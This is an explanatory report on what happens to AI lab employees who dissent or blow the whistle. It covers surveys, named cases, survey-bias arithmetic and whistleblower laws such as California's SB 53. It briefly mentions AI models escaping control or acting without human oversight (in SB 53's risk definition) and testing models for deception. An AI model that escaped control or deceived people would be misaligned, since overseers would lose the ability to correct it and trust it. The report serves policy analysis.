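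AIWI writes in *Call on AI companies* that conversations with insiders left it with an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, but adds that neither it nor the insiders could really know. Koch said on the podcast that there is very little data on how often AI companies retaliate. He drew on well-known cases, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's, and partly on what other whistleblower organisations had told him.

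### How an objection becomes one person's risk

Interviews are better than surveys at explaining where researchers' fears come from. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, lasting 30 to 70 minutes each, and on about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Most of the interviewees worked, or had worked, on making AI products responsible at technology companies, and four were machine-learning staff from outside that field.

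Their interviewees mostly found colleagues friendly to the idea of ethics, but ran into trouble when a concern threatened to delay a product. Managers set launch dates, and promotions depended partly on meeting those dates and on improving measures such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics workers usually had no authority to stop a launch and no figure showing how much harm a delay would prevent. To change anything, they had to persuade the product manager personally, using whatever goodwill they had built up.

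A company that publishes principles can take credit for them, but an individual employee has to decide whether to object and takes the blame for the delay. Ali and colleagues call this the individualization of risk. A man the paper calls Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who spotted a serious problem and had to blow the whistle. He realised "there were really no protections in place for me". Another interviewee, Sam, said that being very loud about slowing things down was "a risky thing to do", because the process did not allow for it.

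Frequent reorganisations made this worse by separating ethics workers from the allies they depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. When a company like that moves an employee who has raised a concern, neither the employee nor anyone else can easily tell whether the move is punishment or part of another reorganisation.

Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure. A woman of colour whom the paper calls Ayesha said the people most invested in the work were often those who had experienced discrimination. They may therefore feel more obliged to speak up and have less protection when they do.

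At a few companies in the study, every project began with an impact assessment and a committee reviewed the sensitive ones. Interviewees mostly liked this formal process. If a committee must examine every sensitive product, the person who raises a problem is doing what the process requires, so a manager who resents the delay has less reason to blame them. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* also attributes the obstacle to workplace culture rather than engineers' ignorance, and the university's researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

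The interviews apply imperfectly to frontier companies. The interviewees' employers ranged from about 6,000 people to hundreds of thousands, while OpenAI and Anthropic were each far smaller at the time of the research. Much of the work concerned fairness in ordinary products rather than the control of very capable models. But Korbak's position at OpenAI in 2026 resembled Dave's in one important way. An evaluator learned about a serious incident through him, and he said the company was still working out the rules at the time.

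### Who answers and who stays away

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, so at most one in six took part. Many of the others refused because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries about privacy. Four of the people who did take part wouldn't let the researchers record them, because they thought it might endanger their position. The study therefore contains fairly direct evidence of fear, but it can't show how afraid the people who refused to take part were, and some of them may only have been busy.

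Every survey on this subject can be skewed by who chooses to respond. It may understate how common fear is if the most frightened employees don't open the link, or overstate it if employees who already distrust their employer are keener to answer. Widder and colleagues' study has the same problem because it relied on volunteers.

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees believe that dissent would endanger their careers. A survey could find a share very different from the true 30%.

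| | Frightened employees who answer | Other employees who answer | Share of answers that report fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally willing | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Frightened employees stay away | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Frightened employees are keener | 20% | 5% | 63% |

The two biases can also occur together, if angry researchers answer and terrified ones don't. They might then cancel out, but readers of the results couldn't tell whether they had.

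The response rate limits how wrong a survey can be. The true share must lie between two extremes, one in which nobody who stayed away is afraid and one in which all of them are:

**lowest possible share = response rate × share of answers that report fear**

**highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)**

If 82% of respondents report fear but only 10% of employees respond, the share of all employees who are afraid could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. With an 80% response rate, the range narrows to between 66% and 86%. Neither Movchan's nor AIWI's published results include a response rate, and AIWI couldn't calculate one because it recruited respondents through a public call.

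A company could get a high response rate by surveying its own staff, but the people most worried about retaliation would be the least likely to answer honestly. Staff can more easily trust an outside organisation, but companies are more reluctant to let one in. Koch told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, 2025) that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign on whistleblowing policies. He wouldn't name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. An employee who knew that their employer had sent the letter would hesitate to fill in AIWI's survey.

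AIWI is running a new survey with Coventry University and has yet to publish the results. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and takes five minutes, or fifteen with an optional second part. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and AIWI advises them not to use a work device. AIWI also promises not to rank companies, so that respondents have no reason to make their employer look better or worse.

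With complete anonymity, though, anyone could pretend to work at OpenAI. To guard against this, AIWI uses separate entry links, looks for inconsistent answers and asks small factual questions that only an insider would get right. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. It presumably means that it collects nothing that would identify anyone. But the employees whose answers would be most useful are also the most likely to notice the contradiction and leave without answering.

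Randomised response, a method the American statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, can protect people who do answer. In a simple version, each person privately tosses a coin, then answers "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. Because anyone might have said "yes" on a coin toss, a "yes" doesn't incriminate them, but the researcher can still estimate the total. If 60% say "yes", about 50 points come from heads, and the other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20%. The method needs a fairly large sample, which is a problem when only a few thousand people qualify, and it doesn't address employees who never open the survey.

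Asking recent leavers the same questions would help show whether current staff are holding back. Leavers can no longer lose the job, so more of them should be willing to answer, just as five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter gave their names. They are probably more critical of the company than those who stayed, and some still have shares or confidentiality terms to consider. But if even those who left for ordinary reasons, such as better pay, reported having stayed silent much more often than current staff did, that would suggest current staff were holding back.

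## What happened to dissenters' careers afterwards

Joshua Achiam thought criticising OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025 might endanger his whole career. Four months later he still worked there, but the company had dissolved the seven-person mission alignment team he led. Tech Brew reports that he described the team's research as "wrapping up" and took the title of "chief futurist". No public evidence links the team's dissolution to his criticism, and OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams in 2024. But his team was meant to keep the company's most ambitious work true to its founding mission, so he may have lost some influence while keeping his salary.

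The careers of people who left are easier to trace, because many publicly took another job. The table shows where twelve of the best-known dissenters had gone by early December 2026. "Unknown" means that no new job seems to be public, though the person may have one.

| Person | Year | Dissent, and how the job ended | Next known position | At a frontier company again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | 2020 | Objected internally when Google wanted a paper withdrawn. Google says she resigned, she says it fired her | Founded a research institute, DAIR | No |
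| Margaret Mitchell | 2021 | Defended Gebru and searched for evidence of mistreatment. Google dismissed her | Hugging Face | No |
| Jan Leike | 2024 | Resigned publicly from OpenAI | Anthropic | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | Resigned publicly from OpenAI | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | No |
| William Saunders | 2024 | Resigned from OpenAI, then signed *A Right to Warn* | Public advocacy, later Anthropic | Yes |
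| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Sent OpenAI's board a memo on security. OpenAI dismissed him | Founded an investment firm | No |
| Mrinank Sharma | 2026 | Resigned publicly from Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zoë Hitzig | 2026 | Resigned publicly from OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jacob Coxon | 2026 | Resigned publicly from Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tomek Korbak | 2026 | Dealt with an outside evaluator. OpenAI dismissed him | Unknown | Unknown |
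| Jasmine Wang | 2026 | Supported a slowdown. OpenAI dismissed her | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mikita Balesni | 2026 | Worked with outside safety groups. OpenAI dismissed him | Unknown | Unknown |

All six people who left before 2026 found or created skilled work. The six people whose outcomes are unknown all left in 2026, so the lack of information probably has more to do with how recently they left than with failure to find work. If people have a 30% chance of an offer each month, 49% will still have none after two months, which is how long Korbak, Wang and Balesni have had to find work.

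### The ones a rival hired

Leike's public criticism of OpenAI did not stop Anthropic from hiring him about two weeks after he left. He resigned from OpenAI in mid-May 2024, complained publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and announced on 28 May that he had joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

Saunders is a more useful case, because he was less famous than Leike and criticised the whole industry. In September 2024, seven months after leaving OpenAI, he told a US Senate hearing that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists him as now working at Anthropic but doesn't give his start date, so he may have spent anything from a few months to more than a year outside the frontier companies.

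The same page lists what the other named signatories of the 2024 letter did next. Daniel Ziegler, who helped organise it, works on testing alignment methods at Anthropic, though he may have joined before the letter came out. Neel Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind. Jacob Hilton heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Ramana Kumar leads an open-source project on checking software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Carroll Wainwright left OpenAI in the month of the letter and by August had a technical job at an organisation he hasn't named. So at least three of the seven work at a frontier company, and public criticism didn't stop any of them from doing technical work.

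OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov along with Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He has since worked at Anthropic and has a post at New York University. He isn't known to have dissented from anything, but Anthropic hired him despite the kind of accusation that should worry a competitor most.

Leike, Saunders, Ziegler and Izmailov all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, though not all directly. Anthropic's founders had themselves quarrelled with OpenAI, and a hiring manager there may regard a safety dispute with OpenAI as a recommendation. These cases are therefore good evidence that Anthropic will hire OpenAI's critics, but almost no evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI would hire Anthropic's critics. Sharma and Coxon could be the first real test of whether those companies would, if either wants to return to a frontier AI company.

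### Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions and said she would work out a leaving date if Google couldn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, but the company did not reinstate her.

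Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account and dismissed her in February 2021, saying she had broken its security policies and moved confidential files outside the company. Five years later, OpenAI made a similar accusation against three of its safety researchers.

Neither woman had trouble staying in AI research. Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on the first anniversary of losing her job, with $3.7 million from foundations. Mitchell agreed to join Hugging Face about six months after her dismissal and became its chief ethics scientist. Hugging Face knew of the accusation against her, which newspapers around the world had reported, and hired her to do much the same work as before.

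But they lost the access and influence they had at Google, where they could examine large models before the public saw them and sometimes tell the people building them to change something. DAIR's starting budget would not pay for even a small fraction of one frontier training run, and Hugging Face mostly hosts models that other companies have already released. Leaving Google isn't much of a loss to someone who thinks criticism works better from outside, and Gebru has said for years that research on AI's harms should be independent of the companies that profit from AI.

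The cases are also old. In early 2021, ChatGPT didn't exist, the market for AI researchers was much smaller, and few companies built large language models. A researcher with Mitchell's record would probably get more offers now.

### Choosing not to return

Four of the twelve people in the table work outside the frontier companies, and it is unknown whether six others do. No one in the table seems to have said publicly that a frontier company turned them down, and several have explained why they would rather be elsewhere, so these numbers are not clear evidence of exclusion.

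Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, gave the fullest explanation for leaving. He left in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, and that he expected warnings about AI to carry more weight from a nonprofit because people often dismiss them as hype when they come from industry. He seems to have left on good terms, since he thanked Sam Altman for comments on a draft of his announcement, and he could very likely have stayed or gone to a rival. He later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

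Kokotajlo made a similar complaint, telling Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. If a company already prevents researchers from publishing, they lose less by leaving than it seems. They give up access to unreleased models but gain the freedom to write. Kokotajlo used that freedom to produce *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, which more people have probably read than anything he could have published at OpenAI.

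Aschenbrenner moved furthest from research. Two months after his dismissal he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on how soon very capable AI might arrive, and then founded an investment firm of the same name. By the summer of 2025 the firm managed more than $1.5 billion. He had little reason to apply to a frontier company, though one might have refused to hire him.

Coxon is also considering work outside the companies. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he said in an interview that he might write independent commentary like *AI 2027*, or work for an auditor or a transparency body. Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that he hoped to study poetry. Hitzig, who left over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, was already an academic economist.

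People's stated preferences aren't completely reliable. A researcher who expects every frontier company to reject them won't apply, and may sincerely come to prefer the alternative. Few people would announce that they had applied to four companies and heard nothing. Treating the choice as free also overlooks that it can become permanent. Someone who leaves to write essays knows a great deal about unreleased models on the first day and much less a year later, when the companies have trained several new ones. They may then find it hard to return even if nobody holds their dissent against them.

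Brundage, Kokotajlo and probably Gebru have stayed out of frontier AI companies more by choice than because they were excluded. Each had strong objections to how these companies work, and each has since largely done what they said they wanted to do after leaving.

### What they feared and what they lost

Saunders and Kokotajlo both risked losing a large amount of money in vested OpenAI equity, but they may have lost nothing, because the company promised not to cancel it. There is no public information on whether Saunders has been able to sell his.

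Coxon lost his Anthropic shares because he left after four months, and employees had to stay for six before any equity vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If he had waited until early November, his first instalment would have vested shortly before the company's shares began trading. The size of his grant isn't public. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he wasn't risking everything he had earned in AI. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

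Losing the shares may even have helped Coxon. Many people suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the technology's power to raise their company's value, and he could reply that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Gizmodo wrote that he would certainly have more career choices than he had the week before. That is plausible for jobs in commentary and policy, but this fame could easily make a frontier company more nervous about hiring him.

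The lasting loss of pay varied even more. Leike joined Anthropic more than two years before its listing, so he has probably become very rich and may be no worse off than if he had stayed at OpenAI and said nothing. Kokotajlo and Gebru run nonprofits, which can't offer shares. Over several years, the gap between nonprofit and frontier-company pay could easily exceed the equity Kokotajlo put at risk.

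People still had reason to be afraid. Someone who considered refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2023, before the company made its promise about vested equity, faced a real threat.

### The people nobody can trace

A list of well-known dissenters leaves out most of those whose careers suffered without public notice. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he suspected other safety researchers had left OpenAI for reasons like his, but he couldn't speak for all of them, and most never explained why they left. Outsiders also can't check whether the four OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* anonymously still work there.

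Dissenters who found good jobs are easier to trace and more willing to talk, which can badly distort the picture. In an invented example, 100 researchers dissent, 20 of them well known and 80 obscure. Frontier companies later shut out 10% of the well-known researchers and 50% of the obscure ones, so 42 of the 100 lose access to frontier work. If a reporter can trace all the well-known researchers, a fifth of the obscure ones who found good jobs and a twentieth of the obscure ones who were shut out, the reporter will find 30 people, of whom only 4, or about 13%, were shut out.

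| | Actual number | Number the reporter traces |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, not shut out | 18 | 18 |
| Well known, shut out | 2 | 2 |
| Obscure, not shut out | 40 | 8 |
| Obscure, shut out | 40 | 2 |
| **Share shut out** | **42%** | **13%** |

The reporter would conclude in good faith that about one in eight dissenters gets shut out, when the real figure is more than three times as high.

The evidence could also be biased in the other direction, because newspapers cover dismissals more readily than they cover someone who objected in a meeting, won the argument and got promoted. People like that are at least as hard to trace as those who lost quietly, and may outnumber them.

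Korbak, Wang and Balesni's careers will be easy to follow because their dismissals were so public, and a new employer could check their records. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, that Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. All three have former colleagues elsewhere who can vouch for them. They also complain of rumours, including one about a shared board-level memo that OpenAI never raised with them. A rival company may have heard that rumour, and the three can't easily refute an accusation that nobody has formally made.

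### Thirty whistleblowers from other fields

Few AI cases exist, so evidence from other industries is useful. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American charity, and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker spent an hour and a half to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed.

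Most results are ranges. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes every case where the answer could have been yes.

| Outcome | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Career harmed | 43–57% | 13–17 |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% | 7–12 |
| Career helped | 17–30% | 5–9 |
| Any retaliation | 57–67% | 17–20 |
| Harassment | 27–37% | 8–11 |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% | 6–9 |
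| Death threats | 13–23% | 4–7 |
| Sought anonymity | 13% | 4 |

At least thirteen people suffered career harm and at most nine were unjustly dismissed, so at least four had their careers damaged in some other way, such as prosecution. Chelsea Manning, who gave American military files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked an intelligence report, were both in the sample and both went to prison. Of the four people who sought anonymity, only Manning and Winner had it broken.

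The study has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker explain. With 30 people, a figure near one half has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The lists contain famous cases in which someone's report succeeded, so they leave out people who complained and got nowhere. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, which is probably why only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, compared with nearly half of the signatories of *A Right to Warn*. Retaliation may also help make a case famous, in which case the figures for harm are too high for whistleblowers in general.

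Applying the results to AI requires even more care. About 43% of the cases concerned government bodies, and intelligence work was the most common field. The typical whistleblower was 45 and worked for an organisation with tens of thousands of staff, whereas Coxon is 27 and left a company of about 5,300. A younger person has more time to recover from a setback, and an AI researcher is much harder to replace than most mid-level officials.

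Most of the sample had also reported something specific, such as fraud or a safety violation, and many had kept going when the first report failed. Half of them first went to someone inside their organisation, but by the end at least 83% had gone outside it. Because the 43–57% figure describes people who had usually escalated a dispute, it applies better to someone who gives an evaluator or a regulator evidence of a hidden accident. A researcher would be wrong to treat it as the risk of raising a concern with a manager or signing a letter with a thousand colleagues.

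Beri and Baker expect dissent in AI to be especially damaging to dissenters personally, because the careers are lucrative and the industry is tight-knit. They are right about the pay, but the effect of a tight-knit industry is less certain. Rumours about a dissenter spread quickly, but so do former colleagues' rebuttals. Leike and Izmailov, for example, joined a company where many people had worked at OpenAI and could judge them from experience.

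The study also can't measure the loss of access to unreleased frontier models, which many safety researchers care about most. Its example of someone whose career benefited from whistleblowing is Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian power company, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner. By that standard, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and perhaps Coxon would also count as having benefited, even though none of them can now look inside an unreleased model.

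### People who exposed corporate fraud

An older and larger study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), found worse outcomes. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the financial regulator or the auditors did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

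"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" describes it as surprising that any employees came forward. It quotes a lawyer for James Bingham, who had reported accounting problems at the copier company Xerox, as saying Bingham would never again get a job in corporate America. The paper also found that money made a difference. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

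Dyck, Morse and Zingales started from frauds rather than a list of famous whistleblowers, so their sample should depend less on who became famous. But the 82% is based on what employees alleged, and it leaves out those who stayed anonymous, many of whom must have succeeded in hiding their identity. It also mostly describes what happened in the old job, so someone whose employer pushed them out but who found a better job a month later would still count toward it.

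The comparison with people who expose fraud is strongest for an AI researcher who reveals that a company lied, because executives then have a lot to lose and a strong motive to discredit the researcher. It is weak for public resignations such as Leike's and Coxon's. Neither accused anyone of a crime, and much of what Coxon said about the danger of AI agreed with what the heads of these companies had already said publicly. Leike was also harder to replace than an accountant who exposes fraud. Thousands of people have an accountant's skills, so employers can avoid even a slight risk by hiring someone else, but a company that wanted Leike had no equivalent candidate.

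Fraud whistleblowers have an advantage over AI researchers because they have more potential employers. An accountant whom every large corporation avoids could still keep the books of a hospital or a family business. If four or five AI companies avoid a researcher, no smaller firm can offer the same work.

### Unemployment or exclusion

Well-known technical researchers who dissent don't seem to usually face lasting unemployment. None of the six people in the table with a known next position did. But this sample is very small and isn't random. Even in a random sample of six, finding no cases would be reasonably consistent with a true rate as high as 39%.

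Four of those six never went back to frontier work, although Kokotajlo and Gebru had good reasons of their own not to, and Aschenbrenner found something more profitable. Mitchell is the hardest to classify because she continued similar research at a company that doesn't train frontier models, and nothing public shows whether a frontier company would have hired her.

Being dismissed may matter more than having dissented. Both people who returned had resigned, and none of the three whose employers pushed them out returned. This could easily be chance, because even if the way a job ended made no difference, there would be a 20% chance that both returners were among the three who resigned. Izmailov's case also casts doubt on the pattern, since Anthropic employed him after OpenAI fired him.

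The cases also include almost no one from several groups. Nobody in the table is known to have held an employer-dependent work visa when their job ended, and nearly all had published well-known work or led a team. No new job has been reported for Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 in a disputed case. Wang is the only programme manager in the table, so her next job will be some of the first public evidence of how people in non-research roles fare.

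## Laws, support funds and collective action that lower the cost

What happened to past dissenters depended heavily on who they were and which companies wanted to hire them. A junior researcher can't quickly become sought-after, but a law, a legal fund or a thousand co-signers can still lower the expected cost of speaking out by reducing p, the probability of punishment, or one of the losses that follow it.

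### Three whistleblower laws

For staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, available on FindLaw. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would create similar federal rights. The European Union's whistleblower directive, passed in 2019, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

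| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not passed | In force |
| Who can use it | "Covered employees", who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and some job applicants |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failure to respond properly to a substantial danger | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU law |
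| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer, an authority and, in some cases, the public |
| What the worker must show | The report contributed to the punishment | The same | They made a report and then suffered harm |
| What the employer must then prove | It would have done the same anyway | The same | It had justified reasons |
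| Remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. Under the two American texts, a worker only has to show that the report was probably one reason for the dismissal. The company then needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that without his security memo, OpenAI would have warned him instead of firing him. If a court accepted that claim and the law protected the memo, OpenAI would probably lose.

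SB 53 can also help quickly, because a judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a company retaliated can order temporary relief before trial, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Putting a researcher back on the payroll would keep the salary, vesting and visa going, so it would reduce almost every loss in the expected-cost formula. Damages awarded three years later would come too late for someone who had 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. But the order might not restore access to unreleased models, and the company could still discipline the researcher for something unrelated to the report.

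It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors and outside evaluators. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). That title is a little harsh, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. A salesperson, for example, would be protected for telling the attorney general that the company had published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical incident within the required 15 days.

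Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. Anonymity lowers p only if managers can't guess who wrote the report, and they often could if just ten people knew about the problem. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause" to believe the report. LawAI points out that an employee who meets only the first standard has no claim under this section of the law if their name gets out.

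The fine for retaliation in breach of SB 53 is at most $10,000, while other breaches can bring fines of up to $1 million. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company much more than the fine, so any deterrent effect depends on researchers being willing and able to sue.

### The federal bill

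The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have fit Aschenbrenner's case unusually well, because it would protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, including reports to people inside the company with the authority to fix it. It would also cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

The bill deals less well with equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but warn that courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares. Tom, the invented recent recruit, would lose $150,000 in salary and $600,000 in vesting shares during six months without work. If back pay means only salary, doubling it gives him $300,000, less than half of what he lost. If it includes the shares, he gets $1.5 million. Reinstatement could restore the rest of his $3.6 million in unvested shares, but only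 if he felt able to return. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

Under the bill, a researcher would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to bring a court case, or three from learning the relevant facts. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, likes this because it gives people time to find a new job before they sue publicly. But they may have less time, because the bill borrows the department's procedure from an aviation law that requires complaints within 90 days. A researcher who waited a year could have missed the deadline for the initial complaint.

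The bill is unlikely to pass this year. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed it in committee in July. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June its sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress passes neither the bill nor the amendment before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

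Congress could also leave Californian researchers with less protection than they have now. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that this bipartisan draft would protect reports about AI only if they concern violations of federal law. In July its sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section. They list California's SB 53 among the state laws the bill would displace, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. None of these changes is imminent, because efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

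### Europe

The EU directive makes it easiest to prove retaliation. Once a worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report caused the harm. The directive also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. A worker can go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

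Few frontier researchers can use these rights, because national courts apply them mainly to people who work in the EU, and most of these researchers are in San Francisco or London. A researcher in California could send the EU's AI Office an anonymous report, but would struggle to sue in Dublin or Paris if their Californian employer fired them for it.

### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect a researcher who warns that an unreleased model could do great harm but believes the company has done nothing illegal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the law's most important gap. *A Right to Warn* criticized the same gap in 2024.

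SB 53 gives some legal protection to researchers who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't seem to count, nor would a huge cyberattack directed by a person. Researchers therefore have to estimate the possible casualties or damage before they know whether the law protects them, which is unreasonable to expect of someone who has just seen a strange test result.

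The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths, but it would protect a researcher who reports a danger only if the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no comparable law has this condition and that even a cosmetic response would give the company a defence. The company might run one more test, call that an appropriate response and argue that the researcher had nothing to report.

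The gap narrows as companies acquire more legal duties. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who sees a company ignoring its framework can report a violation without predicting any deaths. The EU's AI Act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. British law has almost no gap, because it protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if no one has broken a law. On this point, Google DeepMind's staff in London have better protection than their counterparts at OpenAI.

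### When a different company says no

A whistleblower's long-term loss depends on how other companies treat them after the report. SB 53 protects covered employees, and a candidate rejected by a rival company isn't that company's employee. California's general whistleblower law bans retaliation over a report made in a former job, but the text on FindLaw also refers only to employees, so the law is most useful to someone the rival has already hired.

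Another Californian law, section 98.6 of the Labor Code, goes further by forbidding adverse action against an "applicant for employment" because of conduct that certain other provisions protect. Counsel Stack's *California § 98.6* includes the chapter containing the general whistleblower law among those provisions. A researcher therefore seems to have a claim against another Californian company that refuses to hire them because they told a regulator that OpenAI had broken the law.

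The claim is weaker for someone who warned of a catastrophe that broke no law. Section 98.6 names only chapter 5, and the legislature put SB 53's protections in a separate chapter, numbered 5.1 in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. Section 98.6 also covers applicants who exercised "any rights afforded" to them, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). That phrase might be broad enough to include SB 53, but a court would have to decide.

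Section 98.6 presumes retaliation if the adverse action comes within 90 days of the protected conduct, as the California Department of Industrial Relations explains in *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. This helps someone who loses their job soon after a report more than it helps a job applicant, because the 90 days may well have passed by the time a company has investigated and dismissed a researcher and a rival has rejected their application. The researcher then has to prove why the rival rejected them.

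The federal bill bans blacklisting, so a company that warned its competitors about a former employee would break it, but a competitor that refused to hire the person because of the warning probably wouldn't. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, and a company that declines to hire a candidate has never paid them. A lawyer could argue that the company pays other people who fit the definition, but the ban concerns the terms of a person's employment or "post-employment", which suggests a company they have already worked for.

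The EU Whistleblower Directive bans retaliatory bad references and blacklisting based on an industry-wide agreement, even an informal one. It probably doesn't cover a company that decides on its own not to hire a whistleblower. In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) that whistleblowing law doesn't generally protect outside job applicants.

### Protection for visa holders

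American immigration law forbids companies that employ H-1B workers from retaliating against anyone who reports a violation of the H-1B programme. The ban also protects former employees and job applicants, so it covers retaliation by a prospective employer more clearly than any of the AI laws do. A company that breaks it can lose the right to sponsor foreign workers for at least two years, which would hurt a frontier AI company far more than a $10,000 fine.

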